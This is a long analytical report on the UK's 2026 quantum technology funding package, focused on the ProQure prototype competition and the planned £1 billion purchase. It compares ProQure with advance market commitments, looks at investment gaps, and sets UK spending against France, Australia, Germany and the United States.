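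Quantum sensors are meant to reduce this error by using atoms as the reference. Lasers cool a cloud of atoms almost to absolute zero. As the atoms fall in a vacuum, laser pulses split each atom's wave along two paths and then recombine them. Acceleration shifts one wave against the other by an amount proportional to aT², where a is the acceleration and T is the time between pulses. Doubling T quadruples the signal but requires more room, and vibration on a moving vehicle can hide the signal. Engineers therefore have to make the instruments smaller and tougher before many vehicles can carry them.

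Similar sensors can detect objects underground by measuring gravity, which is slightly weaker above a hole than above solid earth. In 2022, researchers at the University of Birmingham used one outdoors to find a tunnel about two metres wide.

Clocks may be useful sooner than complete navigation systems. Power grids, phone networks and banks often get the time from satellites, whose signals an attacker can block or imitate. An accurate atomic clock on the ground could keep them running if those signals were interrupted.

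Public funding for this work goes back several years. Physics World's *UK announces £45m boost for quantum technology research* describes an earlier package that included £8 million for 12 navigation and timing projects. Aquark, founded by researchers from Southampton in 2021, has received several Innovate UK grants for sensors and clocks that reduce reliance on satellites. In May 2026 the Ministry of Defence said it would fund the company to supply the armed forces. A military customer is better evidence of demand than another research grant, although defence buyers will pay for precision that most civilian users do not need.

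### Secure networks

The networking money supports communications that reveal eavesdropping. In the best-known method, the sender encodes each bit in a photon in one of two ways, chosen at random. The receiver also chooses at random how to measure each photon. They then compare their choices, but not the bits themselves, and keep only the bits where their choices matched.

An eavesdropper who intercepts every photon has to guess how to measure it, and guesses wrongly half the time. Each wrong guess gives the receiver a random result, which is wrong half the time, so a quarter of the kept bits are wrong. If the sender and receiver compare 50 of those bits, the chance that they see no error is (3/4)⁵⁰, or less than one in a million. They discard the bits they compared and use the rest as a secret key to encrypt a message.

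Distance is the main obstacle to quantum communications. Good optical fibre loses half the photons about every 15 kilometres, so only about one in a million gets through 300 kilometres. An ordinary amplifier cannot boost the signal, because it would disturb the photons as an eavesdropper does. Satellites avoid much of this loss because the light travels most of the way through empty space. The UK and Singapore have launched the SpeQtre satellite to test the method. The UK government (2025) also put nearly £3.5 million into a joint competition with Canada for quantum communications on land or in space.

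The security case for these networks is weaker than the government's publicity suggests. In 2020 the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advised against using quantum keys for any government or military purpose. The method needs special equipment and doesn't confirm who is at the other end. The centre recommended new mathematical encryption that quantum computers should be unable to break, which most organisations can install as a software update. When peers asked Vallance about security, he also gave priority to switching to this encryption, which he expected to take a long time.

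A stronger long-term use for networking is connecting small quantum computers so that they work as a larger one. If that works, some of the £125 million would support the computing gains that Oxford Economics projected.

### Software, facilities and skills

The Quantum Software Lab at the University of Edinburgh looks for useful quantum programs. It shares £20 million with the NQCC to test machines independently. Customers need independent tests because companies measure performance in different ways. Elham Kashefi, who leads the lab and is also the NQCC's chief scientist, wants its researchers to work daily with manufacturers and users, so that experience with software can influence the design of future machines.

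The NQCC has experience of bringing these groups together. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) records partnerships with more than 133 organisations. Businesses that received initial funding from the centre later secured another £8.6 million. That is encouraging for a centre whose building opened only in 2024, but it is a small fraction of the £3 billion that UKRI's target implies.

The government has also announced £51.2 million for a National Cryogenics Facility at Daresbury in Cheshire. Superconducting quantum computers must run within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero, and larger machines will need more powerful refrigerators. The money comes from UKRI's general infrastructure fund, so it probably comes on top of the £90 million infrastructure line. Frances Saunders, who chaired a Royal Academy of Engineering review of quantum infrastructure, welcomed the £90 million but said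 it would have to be "targeted and sustained" to make a real difference.

The skills programmes are much smaller. TechFirst, a government scheme that introduces people to technology careers, will pay for up to 100 internships at quantum companies. These could help the companies find junior staff, but 100 is very few compared with the roughly 30,000 people the sector itself would employ in 2045 under the optimistic jobs projection. The £12 million commercialisation centre is for researchers who want to turn their work into products, so it may help create companies but won't do much to relieve the shortage of engineers and technicians.

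### What had started by December 2026

| Programme | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ProQure prototypes | Over £140 million | Companies selected |
| Computing hardware competition | Up to £33 million | Projects due to start in January 2027 |
| National Cryogenics Facility | £51.2 million | Announced |
| National Quantum Standards Network | £10 million | Announced in June |
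| Commercialisation skills centre | £12 million | Being set up |
| TechFirst internships | Up to 100 places | Partnership with companies started |

Final contracts for the ProQure prototypes were still pending, according to EconoTimes' *Britain Chooses Quantinuum for Experimental Trapped-Ion Quantum Platform* (2026). Telecompaper's *UK govt announces new national network for quantum standards* reports that the National Physical Laboratory will set up the standards network. Common standards would let buyers compare components from different suppliers or connect them without special adaptation.

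Work on the skills centre has moved slowly. UKRI planned to publish details in April of the competition to run it, and in mid-November Good News For The UK's *UK marks a decade of quantum investment with new funding for commercialisation* (2026) still described the centre as "being established". The government had also planned further competitions during 2026 for networking equipment, computing applications and algorithms that combine quantum and ordinary computers. A competition for suppliers of sensing and navigation equipment had a deadline of 8 July.

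Innovate UK's £33 million competition, *Scaling performance of quantum computing hardware*, is separate from ProQure. It offers grants for the parts that large error-corrected machines will need, while ProQure pays for prototypes of whole computers. Companies can propose ways to solve some of the main problems in making quantum computers useful: keeping error rates uniformly below the error-correction threshold, controlling many more qubits, processing error checks faster, or linking separate groups of qubits.

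Each project can receive between £1 million and £3.5 million, so the competition can support between nine and 33 projects. Small companies can claim up to 70% of their costs, medium-sized ones 60% and large ones 50%. A small company with a £2 million grant would therefore have to find at least £860,000 itself. Companies have to do the work in the UK, but Innovate UK cannot make a grant conditional on using British components.

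The competition closed on 18 September, and applicants were due to hear the results on 26 October. Projects last two to three years and must finish by the end of 2029. Any component that takes the full three years will be ready only shortly before the government plans to buy its first large machines.

UKRI's quantum budget for the current financial year is £169 million. The remaining 83% of the four-year total is for the years after March 2027.

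## How ProQure is meant to lead to the purchase of quantum computers

ProQure pays companies to build prototype quantum computers and tests them. The government will use the results to plan a purchase of larger machines after 2030. The purchase has a budget of up to £1 billion, but the government is not bound to buy anything and has not published a price, quantity or specification. ProQure is therefore a research competition that the government intends to follow with a purchase, which is weaker than the "advance commitment" Rachel Reeves described in March.

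### The three stages

The competition brief, Innovate UK's *Contracts for Innovation*, describes two phases of development and a separate purchase.

| Stage | Money | Timing | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Up to £14 million per company | 18 to 24 months, ending by September 2028 | A testbed and evidence about how well the design works |
| Phase 2 | Up to £75 million per company | After phase 1; no dates published | A complete computer that can run useful applications |
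| Purchase | Up to £1 billion in total | "Beyond 2030" | Large machines for national use |

In phase 1 each company has to improve its hardware, write the software to run it and plan how to sell the result. It also has to open a testbed to independent evaluators before July 2028. Experienced users must be able to program the machine themselves, and a live dashboard has to show how well it is working.

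Innovate UK set no minimum number of qubits or maximum error rate. Each company proposes its own milestones, with measurable targets. This lets very different designs compete, including analogue machines, which imitate a physical system directly instead of running a sequence of operations. But a company could meet all its targets and still be far behind a rival.

Companies that pass the technical and commercial assessments in phase 1 can apply for phase 2. Innovate UK has not announced how many phase 2 contracts it will award. Eleven contracts at the full £75 million would cost £825 million, well above the government's four-year budget for quantum computing, so most of the phase 1 companies will probably not get one. If phase 2 lasts two years, it will end in late 2030 at the earliest.

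The purchase is a separate exercise. Phase 1 "does not involve the purchase of any solution", and companies that take part do not automatically get a place in the later procurement, which may be competitive. On those terms, passing both phases does not guarantee a sale, and a company that never entered ProQure could win the order.

### How companies were chosen

Applicants had from 27 March to 29 May 2026 to apply. They answered seven scored questions in at most 3,550 words in total, plus appendices. Innovate UK allowed as much space for the sales forecast and route to market as for the technical design.

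Five independent assessors scored each application. Companies that did well could go on to an interview, with a presentation of up to 40 minutes and up to 70 minutes of questions. Before the interview, they could send a four-page reply to the assessors' criticisms. The interview score normally replaced the score for the written application.

A high score did not guarantee a contract, because Innovate UK reserved the right to choose a portfolio balanced across technologies, locations and market readiness (how close each machine is to being a product).

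A mix of technologies is sensible when nobody knows which type of qubit will work best. Suppose each of eleven companies has a 10% chance of building a useful machine. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or 69%. If all eleven use the same type of qubit and succeed or fail together, the probability is 10%. Real companies' chances are partly linked, because they share some problems, such as error correction, but not others. Spreading contracts around the country has no such technical benefit, though it may help local economies.

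### What the winners are paid and what they keep

Innovate UK pays all of a company's eligible costs in phase 1 of ProQure. In its separate £33 million hardware competition, even small companies have to pay at least 30% of their own costs. ProQure can cover the full amount because, legally, Innovate UK is buying research services rather than giving grants. At least half the value of each contract has to be for research and development, and companies cannot charge a profit.

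Companies need money of their own to start with, because Innovate UK pays quarterly in arrears and only for completed milestones. The £14 million limit includes VAT, so a company on the maximum contract gets about £11.7 million for its work, or about £490,000 a month over 24 months. If it invoices 30 days after the end of a quarter and is paid 30 days later, it has to cover about five months of spending, or £2.4 million. If it misses a milestone, it waits longer. A start-up with little cash may therefore need new investment even though the contract is fully funded.

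Companies keep the intellectual property they bring to the project and any they create during it. In return, they grant the funder certain royalty-free licences to use what they create. Innovate UK does not take shares in the companies or a cut of later sales. When they apply, companies must intend to exploit the results in or from the UK, but this is weaker than a lasting duty to stay.

### Who runs the programme and tests the machines

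UKRI is in charge of the programme, and its agency Innovate UK runs the competition, signs the contracts and pays the companies. Innovate UK originally ran the competition jointly with the former science department.

The NQCC leads the technical evaluation. It helps to assess proposals, checks that companies have met their milestones and measures how well the testbeds perform, according to Innovate UK's *Contracts for Innovation* (2026), the slides from an April briefing for applicants. It can bring in outside experts. Companies may keep their machines on their own premises, although the NQCC may agree to host one if there is a good reason and enough room.

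Its results will inform decisions about the later phases. The NQCC expects the government to rule out some types of qubit as well as some companies, so a well-run company could lose out because of the type of qubit it uses.

The centre also knows some of the competitors well. It has been an early customer for British quantum companies, and its testbed and collaboration partners include Aegiq, Quantum Motion and Orca Computing, which all won phase 1 contracts. Experience with their machines should make its tests better informed. But the centre also has a stake in these companies' success, because their failure would reflect badly on its earlier choices. Publishing results for every testbed would let outsiders check its judgement, although companies may want to keep some details secret.

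The role of the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the UK's measurement standards, is less clear. In December the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade wrote that UKRI was delivering ProQure "in coordination with" the NQCC and NPL, but did not explain what NPL would do. NPL would be well suited to making measurements comparable between machines. It already hosts the Quantum Standards Network, which includes the NQCC, according to *World's first national network for quantum standards to boost UK leadership* (2026).

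### The first awards

On 5 December 2026 the department announced that eleven companies would share more than £140 million, an average of about £12.7 million each. Innovate UK had planned up to ten contracts of up to £14 million each, or £140 million in total, so the government seems to have spread about the same budget across one more company.

That total almost certainly includes VAT, because eleven contracts at the maximum would come to only £128 million without it. The companies will therefore receive about £117 million, and the rest will go back to the Treasury as tax.

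The programme is running late. Innovate UK had planned to award the contracts on 17 September and start every project on 1 October, but in December the department still wrote that the companies "will be contracted". If the projects start on 1 January 2027 and the testbed deadline stays the same, companies will have 18 months to prepare their testbeds instead of 21. The department gave no reason for the delay. The change of government may have contributed, since the interviews were due to begin on 20 July, the day Keir Starmer resigned.

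The department described the work of three of the winners:

- Aegiq, from Sheffield, is developing a photonic quantum computer.
- Quantum Motion, from London, is building a silicon machine and will explore uses in new materials and batteries.
- ORCA will connect its project to the UK's supercomputer network, so that researchers, businesses and government can try it.

Woollacott (2026), in *Government backs 11 quantum firms with £140m investment*, named a fourth, Diraq, which plans an open testbed for error-correction research. She also reported that Aegiq aims to build its prototype from modular chips, which should be easier to manufacture reliably and combine into larger systems.

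All four use photons or silicon, the two approaches with the least published evidence of working logical qubits. It is reasonable to take that risk in a prototype programme, because £14 million is little to spend to find out that a design does not scale. At least one other winner is developing a trapped-ion machine, which uses better-tested technology.

### Reeves's pledge and the competition rules

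In her Mais lecture, Reeves promised to buy machines from "the first UK companies" to succeed in building them "at commercial scale", which she called "firing the starting gun on a global race". Under ProQure, officials will judge the prototypes, may balance technologies and locations, and will decide later what to buy. Companies therefore don't know in advance exactly what they must achieve to win a purchase, and the first to succeed may not get one.

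Her promise to buy from UK companies also does not match the competition rules, which let organisations based anywhere in the world apply for phase 1. Innovate UK told foreign applicants to plan a UK presence or find a British partner, and every winner has to do most of the work in the UK. On the day of the lecture, UKRI wrote that the programme was inviting companies "from across the globe".

The government described all eleven winners as "UK-based", including Diraq, which was founded in Sydney. If ministers use the same definition for the £1 billion purchase, a foreign company with a British subsidiary could qualify as one of Reeves's "UK companies".

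Procurement law would make a stricter definition difficult. Under the Procurement Act 2023, public bodies generally cannot discriminate against suppliers from countries that have procurement agreements with the UK, including the United States and EU members. Phase 1 uses an exemption for research and development, but buying finished computers probably would not qualify.

Ministers could try to use a national security exemption instead. Reeves promised guidance on how to apply such exemptions in critical industries, and said the government would not be "agnostic about where things are made and who makes them". Westminster Brief's *Public Procurement* (2026) records that Chris Ward, a Cabinet Office minister, told MPs in June that he had just published guidance on using the government's £400 billion procurement budget to protect national security. That makes a preference for British suppliers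 more likely, but it does not reserve the quantum purchase for them.

Ministers have nonetheless kept calling the purchase a commitment. Reeves had "pledged to procure" the machines, and Kendall announced a "commitment to procuring and deploying" them by the early 2030s. In June the UK Government still listed the purchase among its "bold commitments". In December the department wrote of a "clear future commitment", but it also said phase 1 would help "shape plans for" a purchase with a budget of up to £1 billion. The second description is closer to the competition rules, which contain no stronger promise.

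### How an advance market commitment works

The NQCC called the £1 billion an "advanced market commitment". In an advance market commitment, as it is usually known, a buyer promises, before a product exists, to buy it if it meets set conditions. Economists developed the idea mainly for vaccines needed in poor countries. A drug company may spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing such a vaccine, and if it expects governments and charities to then press for a price that barely covers the cost of making each dose, it may never begin.

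The promise has to make the expected profit larger than the cost of development. In symbols, a company should invest if

s × b × Q × (P − c) > D

Here s is the chance the product works, b is the chance the buyer keeps its promise, Q is the number sold, P is the price, c is the cost of making each one, and D is the development cost. A good commitment fixes P and Q, sets a specification that lets the company estimate s, and is binding enough to bring b close to 1.

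The best-known example is for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments, including the UK's, and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion, and the scheme took effect in 2009. It worked like this:

- **Price.** Manufacturers received $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of their supply, half of it from the $1.5 billion. After that they could charge no more than $3.50.
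- **Quantity.** The target was 200 million doses a year. A company that agreed to supply 15% of this for ten years could claim 15% of the fund. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, guaranteed some early orders, but later sales depended on demand from poor countries.
- **Specification.** The vaccine had to protect against particular strains that were common in those countries. An independent committee decided which products qualified.
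- **Binding force.** The donors signed legal agreements, and the World Bank undertook to provide the money on schedule even if a donor paid late.

GSK and Pfizer each agreed in 2010 to supply 30 million doses a year. Each could claim $225 million from the fund, enough to pay the extra $3.50 per dose on about 64 million doses. If countries ordered every dose offered, each company would receive about $1.28 billion over ten years. The companies could therefore compare a definite price and a likely volume with the cost of building more factories.

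By 2020 the programme had helped to vaccinate more than 150 million children, and economists who had worked on the idea estimated that it had saved about 700,000 lives. It is harder to tell how many of these children would have had the vaccine anyway. Both companies had products on the market or close to it when they signed, so the scheme mainly encouraged them to make more doses rather than to invent something new.

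### How ProQure compares

| Feature | Pneumococcal vaccine | ProQure purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $7 a dose at first, then no more than $3.50 | None published |
| Quantity | Target of 200 million doses a year, with some early orders guaranteed | None, only a spending limit |
| Specification | Published, with an independent committee to apply it | None published |
| Binding force | Legal agreements backed by the World Bank | None |

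ProQure does not yet have any of the four features. "Up to £1 billion" caps spending but sets no minimum, so the government could buy one small machine, or none. The closest thing to a specification is the NQCC's statement that the machines should perform a billion operations by 2031. Innovate UK did not make this a condition of the purchase, and Reeves did not define "commercial scale".

The government has not set the money aside either. In Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026), Reeves told MPs that existing budgets in the current spending review period would cover almost everything she had announced that day. Those budgets end before the planned purchase. In June Patrick Vallance, then the science minister, described the money as part of "a future spending review", according to The Quantum Insider's *UK Poised to Turn Scientific Excellence in Quantum Into Economic Growth* (2026). He also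 put it at £1.2 billion rather than £1 billion. VAT at 20% would account for the difference, but he did not explain it.

Innovate UK warned applicants that it could withdraw even its phase 1 funding decisions without notice if the government dropped the initiative.

The UK government has made firmer promises to wind and solar developers. Its Contracts for Difference guarantee them a set price for their electricity for many years, often before they have built the farms. The government could have signed similar contracts for quantum computers, with payment due only if a machine passed agreed tests.

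The government had a good reason not to make a binding promise to buy quantum computers in 2026. The vaccine donors could write a clear specification because they knew roughly what the finished vaccine would be. Nobody knows which kind of quantum computer will be most useful in 2031, or how many operations it will have to perform to do anything commercially valuable. A binding promise to buy machines capable of a billion operations could leave taxpayers with expensive computers that met the specification but had few customers.

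In *UK Commits £2 Billion to Quantum Technologies, Launches First-of-Its-Kind Procurement Programme*, the quantum consultant Marin Ivezic also argued for testing first. He compared ProQure with serious defence procurement, in which the buyer should "evaluate first, commit second, scale third". This describes ProQure more accurately than "advance market commitment" does, because the government commits only after the tests. Companies therefore have to spend much of their development money before they know what the government will buy.

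### Whether a loose promise attracts investors

The Treasury expects the programme to help companies "prove there is demand for their services" and "raise additional capital" (*UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*). Vallance had made the same argument to the House of Lords in February, when he listed procurement among the ways to keep quantum companies in Britain and spoke of "giving the signals that can leverage the investment" they need (Hansard).

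Investors already back companies that will probably fail, in the hope that a few will succeed, so even the possibility of a government order could encourage them by improving the odds a little. Passing the NQCC's tests could help more, because most investors cannot judge a quantum computer themselves and would learn a good deal from an independent laboratory's findings about which designs work.

A first government order could also bring in other customers, because a bank or drug company might be more willing to pay for a machine that the government had already tested and bought. In June, Vallance announced a Quantum Growth Alliance to connect quantum companies with large potential users, including HSBC, GSK, BP and Rolls-Royce. He described it as a partnership to plan for adoption, not as a group of buyers.

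People in the industry mostly agree with the Treasury. Sue Daley of the technology trade association techUK said in *UK’s "Quantum leap" to help beat disease, deliver high-paid jobs* that the plan to buy machines "gives industry the confidence to invest and grow". Boger argued in *Why the UK’s quantum procurement strategy matters more than the £2bn headline* that the plan matters more than the size of the package. These endorsements are weak evidence because most come from people who stand to benefit. Boger is an executive at the quantum computer company QuEra, and Quantum Motion, whose chief executive praised the programme in March, has since won a contract.

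The first objection is that the promised order is too small to justify the investment by itself. If the government spends the full £1 billion and suppliers make a 20% profit on it, they earn £200 million in total. That is an average of £18 million for each of the eleven companies now in phase 1, even if no outsider wins anything. If there is only an even chance that the purchase goes ahead, the average expected profit falls to £9 million. Oxford Quantum Circuits alone has raised £260 million, so investors would need to expect much larger sales to other customers.

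Private money was also arriving before ProQure existed. The NQCC put worldwide venture investment in quantum technology at more than £10 billion in 2025, and the total raised by British start-ups at over £1 billion. If a British company raises money in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether it would have done so without ProQure. Despite this investment, a 2026 paper on the website of William Hague, a former foreign secretary, argued that many of Britain's leading quantum companies cannot get enough capital at home. Digital Watch's *UK Government commits up to £2 billion to quantum technologies* reported warnings from industry that private capital will matter as much as public money.

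Investors also have a recent reason to be careful about the British government's promises to buy computers. In 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh for a supercomputer expected to cost about £800 million. The new Labour government shelved the project in August 2024, saying the Conservatives had not set aside the money, then revived it in June 2025 with up to £750 million. A company that had hired staff for the original project would have faced ten months of uncertainty. The quantum purchase also depends on a future budget, and the ministers who announced it have already left their posts.

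The government's loose promise to buy quantum computers probably helps, but mainly companies that investors already find attractive. The development contracts are likely to matter more, because a company that wins the maximum in both phases would receive £89 million, including VAT, before any purchase. The government could strengthen its promise without choosing a technology now by publishing a specification and committing to a minimum purchase when phase 2 opens in 2028, once it has results from the testbeds. Companies would then know what they had to build before they spent the £75 million.

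## How much of the gain the UK could keep

British companies could rent foreign quantum computers over the internet, so the UK could get most of the projected £212 billion without building any machines. But the jobs projection covers only the industry that builds the computers. Most of the money in the March package goes to that industry, so the package does more for jobs than for the much larger gain from using the machines.

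### What Britain would lose by renting

If British firms rented every quantum computer from abroad, the country would keep the productivity gain minus the rent. If rent were 5% of the gain, the UK would keep £201 billion of the £212 billion. At 20% it would keep £170 billion, and at 50% it would keep £106 billion. These figures assume that Oxford Economics did not already subtract the cost of computing time.

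The rent would depend mainly on competition. Several rival makers would push the price down towards the cost of running the machines, while a single dominant maker could charge each customer almost as much as the machine was worth to them. The French Treasury has warned that mergers among quantum companies could eventually restrict competition, as has happened with AI chips, and slow the spread of the technology.

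The French Treasury also used Oxford Economics' figures to estimate what quantum computing could add to France's GDP. The gain to users is therefore not limited to the country that builds the best machines, and France's gain need not reduce Britain's.

Access to quantum computers is a better argument for having machines in Britain. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Jonathan Legh-Smith, who runs the trade association UKQuantum, told MPs that the main security risk was lacking computing facilities at home that adversaries might have. A foreign government could also restrict exports or online access. But a machine in Britain can reduce that risk even if a foreign company supplies it.

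Duncan Jones of the quantum computer company Quantinuum was more worried about too much attention to sovereignty. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it could weaken Britain's strength in software and applications, and that researchers needed the best computers "wherever they are in the world". Quantinuum sells such computers, so it would benefit from this advice. The advice is still good for anyone who wants the £212 billion, since banks and drug companies gain nothing from choosing a British computer over a better foreign one.

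### How little of the package helps users

ProQure and the £33 million hardware competition both pay companies that make quantum computers or their parts. Much less of the money helps other businesses use the computers. In June 2026 the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Quantum Technologies, a group of MPs and peers, published *Seizing the UK's Quantum Decade*, a white paper of essays by companies and researchers. In it, the British manufacturer ORCA Computing praised two schemes that help businesses use quantum computers, the NQCC's SparQ and Digital Catapult's Quantum Technologies Access Programme. ORCA argued that large private companies now had to take over from government as the main force behind the technology, but that many were reluctant to invest without a clear return.

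In their Tony Blair Institute paper, Mökander and colleagues found that fewer large companies were adopting quantum technology in the UK than in the Netherlands, Australia or Canada. They proposed tax relief for companies that run trials, and lower National Insurance for those that hire quantum staff. Manjari Chandran-Ramesh, an investor at Amadeus Capital Partners, suggested to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that ministers persuade multinational companies to base their quantum teams in Britain, so that start-ups from other countries would follow their customers there.

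The case for subsidising trials now is weaker than the case for preparing to adopt the technology later. No current machine can do commercially valuable work better than an ordinary computer, so a company that runs a trial in 2027 is mostly paying to train its staff. That training has some value, because a company with no quantum specialists would need time to find uses for a good machine once one became available. A few people in each company could look for those uses, which would cost far less than building hardware.

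Without the government's programmes, the gain to users would probably come a little later, but most of it would still come if the technology worked. The quantum sector would lose more, perhaps the 40% or so that Oxford Economics estimated for Sussex.

### Companies that moved abroad

Oxford Ionics, a University of Oxford spin-out that builds trapped-ion computers, is the best-known case. The American company IonQ bought it in 2025 for about $1.1 billion, nearly all in IonQ shares. Ministers used their powers over takeovers to insist that its hardware, research and intellectual property stay in Britain, according to *Quantum reap*, an article in The Economist.

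MPs and witnesses disagreed about how much the UK had lost. Jessica Wade, a physicist at Imperial College London, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Oxford Ionics was keeping a huge part, if not all, of its research base in Britain. Kit Malthouse, a Conservative MP, replied that the company had become "a huge funnel for UK currency back to the US". He later mentioned Cadbury, whose American buyer, Kraft, broke a promise to keep a factory near Bristol open.

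Both can be right, because GDP counts what people produce in the UK, whoever owns the company. If Oxford Ionics keeps its laboratories in Oxford, its staff still count towards the jobs projection and their output towards GDP. The profits go to IonQ's shareholders, which lowers Britain's national income but not its GDP. The conditions on the sale have more force than Kraft's promise did, because IonQ could face a large fine for breaking them. They protect what Oxford Ionics already had, but they cannot make IonQ put its next factory in Britain.

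By a rough calculation, even if foreigners owned the whole sector, the UK would lose profits worth less than 1% of the £212 billion. If wages and other employment costs take £80,000 of the £128,020 that each worker in the sector produces, about £48,000 is left for the owners and for replacing equipment. With 30,000 workers, the number in the optimistic scenario for 2045, this comes to £1.4 billion a year. The lost profit could be far more if a British company came to dominate the world market, but the Oxford Economics projection does not assume that any will.

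PsiQuantum is a different case because it left early. Its founders worked at the University of Bristol, set the company up in California in 2016 and have expanded it mainly in the United States. Mökander and colleagues describe it as a Bristol spin-out, while The Quantum Insider (2025) calls it a Silicon Valley start-up with Australian roots. It has since raised $1 billion in a single funding round, then the largest ever for a quantum computing start-up. Britain missed the jobs PsiQuantum created as it grew, and a rule about takeovers would not have kept them.

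Universal Quantum, a University of Sussex spin-out, stayed in the UK but set up a subsidiary in Hamburg to win a 2022 contract to build a trapped-ion computer for the German Aerospace Center. Mökander and colleagues put the contract at about £70 million, but the company announced it as €67 million, or about £58 million. Either figure is about twice what the UK gave seven hardware companies in total the following year. This is good evidence that a large government order can determine where a company hires.

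### Companies that came to Britain

The same method also benefits Britain. Diraq, which began in Sydney, must do most of its ProQure work in the UK. Infleqtion has supplied its machine to the NQCC, and IonQ is investing at the University of Cambridge. Chandran-Ramesh told MPs that few other countries had attracted so many quantum companies from abroad.

It can be hard to say which country a company like Quantinuum belongs to. It began as Cambridge Quantum, in a small office in Cambridge, and merged in 2021 with the quantum computing business of the American company Honeywell. Jones told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it now employs 200 people in Britain, most of them on software. Its best-known hardware, including Helios, comes from the United States.

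Britain may have an advantage in software. Mökander and colleagues argued that software companies need less capital than hardware companies, so they are under less pressure to move abroad or sell to a foreign buyer. A British software company can also earn money from machines made anywhere. The 2045 projection depends heavily on new algorithms for finance and business services, but ProQure pays mainly for whole computers.

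The number of specialist quantum companies is less encouraging. Mökander and colleagues counted 64 in the UK out of 513 worldwide, second to the United States. A newer industry count reported by UKTN found 56 out of 556, just behind Canada's 59. The UK's share therefore fell from 12% to 10%. Part of the fall may be due to changes in how the compilers classify companies, because they also seem to have revised the earlier American figure. In February 2026 Patrick Vallance, then the science minister, put the share at about 11%, according to Parallel Parliament's *Quantum Technology* (2026).

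The government aims for the UK to have a 15% share of the world quantum market and of private investment in it by 2033. The number of companies does not measure either share, since one large company can outsell 50 small ones.

### Why growing companies look for money in America

Start-ups usually raise money in stages. Seed money pays for the first staff and experiments, a "series A" round pays for a product, and series B, C and D rounds pay for expansion. In each round a lead investor negotiates the share price, puts in a large share of the money and normally takes a seat on the board. Other investors then join on the same terms.

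Chandran-Ramesh told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that British quantum companies do well in early funding rounds but struggle to find a lead investor at series B and later. Chief executives spend weeks looking for one, mostly in the United States. British funds often join afterwards, but the American investor has the board seat and may want the company to move. She did not think foreign money was bad in itself, because it pays for work in Britain.

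Malthouse asked why investors in a financial centre as large as London would ignore good companies. Chandran-Ramesh blamed the institutions that venture funds raise money from. She said American university endowments are used to waiting many years for a risky return, while British institutions rarely invest in this kind of fund. Her own firm's backers include institutions in Japan and Korea. She doubted that tax was the main problem.

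Her explanation is convincing, although she manages such funds and would gain if more institutions invested in them. It also suggests that Mökander and colleagues' proposal to revive the Corporate Venturing Scheme would not achieve much. The scheme gave companies tax relief on investments in start-ups between 2000 and 2010. By Mökander and colleagues' figures, it channelled £132 million into 579 companies, or about £228,000 each, whereas Jones put the capital invested so far in Quantinuum alone at just under £2 billion.

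Legh-Smith's idea fits the problem better. He told MPs that Britain already has specialist funds with expertise in quantum technology, but they are too small to lead later funding rounds, so the simplest solution is to make them bigger. The government could invest in these funds without ministers having to choose individual companies.

The state-owned British Business Bank could also lead more funding rounds. In November 2025 Mökander and colleagues wrote that it was unable to lead them, and contrasted the UK with Finland, where pension funds and public investors helped the quantum computer company IQM raise $320 million. The bank's £100 million investment in Oxford Quantum Circuits makes this criticism partly out of date. Contributors to the parliamentary group's white paper still wanted the bank to invest more actively across the sector, according to The Quantum Insider's *UK Risks Repeating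 Semiconductor and AI Mistakes Unless Government Acts Now*.

### Whether UK funding is a tenth of that in France and Australia

The two sponsors' main argument for more public money was that Britain spends far less on quantum hardware than its competitors. The claim exists in three versions, which do not mean the same thing:

- IBM wrote that UK hardware funding *per company* is ten times smaller than in major competitors, including France and Australia.
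- Oxford Economics wrote that the UK government's hardware funding *as a whole* is more than ten times smaller than in "peer nations".
- Mökander and colleagues wrote that the UK's *largest announcements* for particular hardware projects are ten times smaller than those of France and Australia.

In 2023 the UK made its largest quantum award up to then, $37.6 million for seven companies. According to The Quantum Insider, Australia's federal and Queensland governments put A$940 million (about US$617 million) into PsiQuantum alone in 2024, about 16 times the UK award. France's largest programme, PROQCIMA, offers five companies up to €500 million, about 14 times the UK award.

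The gap per company was wider than IBM claimed. The seven British companies received an average of $5.4 million each, while PsiQuantum received about 115 times that. The French average was up to €100 million per company, about 20 times the British one. But these comparisons are between a prototype scheme and much larger investments, so they measure how far each government concentrated its money more than how much it spent.

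The second version is misleading about total spending. Mökander and colleagues put the UK ahead of France and Germany on total public funding for quantum, and the newer count reported by UKTN puts it fourth in the world, behind China, Japan and the United States, with commitments of $5.49 billion. Britain had spread its money thinly, with most Innovate UK quantum awards between £100,000 and £210,000.

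ProQure's first phase pays an average of £12.7 million per company, about three times the 2023 average. A company that won the maximum in both phases would get £89 million including VAT, close to the French average of about £86 million. Australia's investment in PsiQuantum is still more than five times that £89 million.

Australia's larger award means it will lose a great deal if PsiQuantum's photonic design fails. The UK has spread the risk over eleven companies, but may not give any of them enough. Jones warned the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that "£10 million here or £20 million there" would not create a national industry. ProQure's first phase offers contracts of almost exactly that size, and even £89 million is less than a twentieth of what Quantinuum has spent. In the second phase, the government will therefore have to choose a few companies and support them properly,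 or leave most of the cost to private investors.

### Whether the UK was first to commit to a purchase

In March the science department described the UK as the first country to commit to buying large quantum computers in advance. Four other governments already had programmes with a similar aim.

| Country and programme | Money | What it pays for | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: ProQure purchase, announced 2026 | Up to £1 billion | Large machines after 2030 | No obligation to buy |
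| France: PROQCIMA, 2024 | Up to €500 million | Development by five French start-ups, with two prototypes by 2032 | Signed framework agreements, but the state can drop companies along the way |
| Australia: PsiQuantum, 2024 | A$940 million | Shares, grants and loans for a company building a large machine in Brisbane | Agreement with one company |
| Germany: Aerospace Center programme, from 2021 | €740 million | Prototypes and related technology, partly from outside companies | Signed contracts for particular machines |
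| United States: Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, from 2024 | Up to about $316 million per company | Research and tests of whether designs can be useful by 2033 | Contracts for each stage, with no promise to buy |

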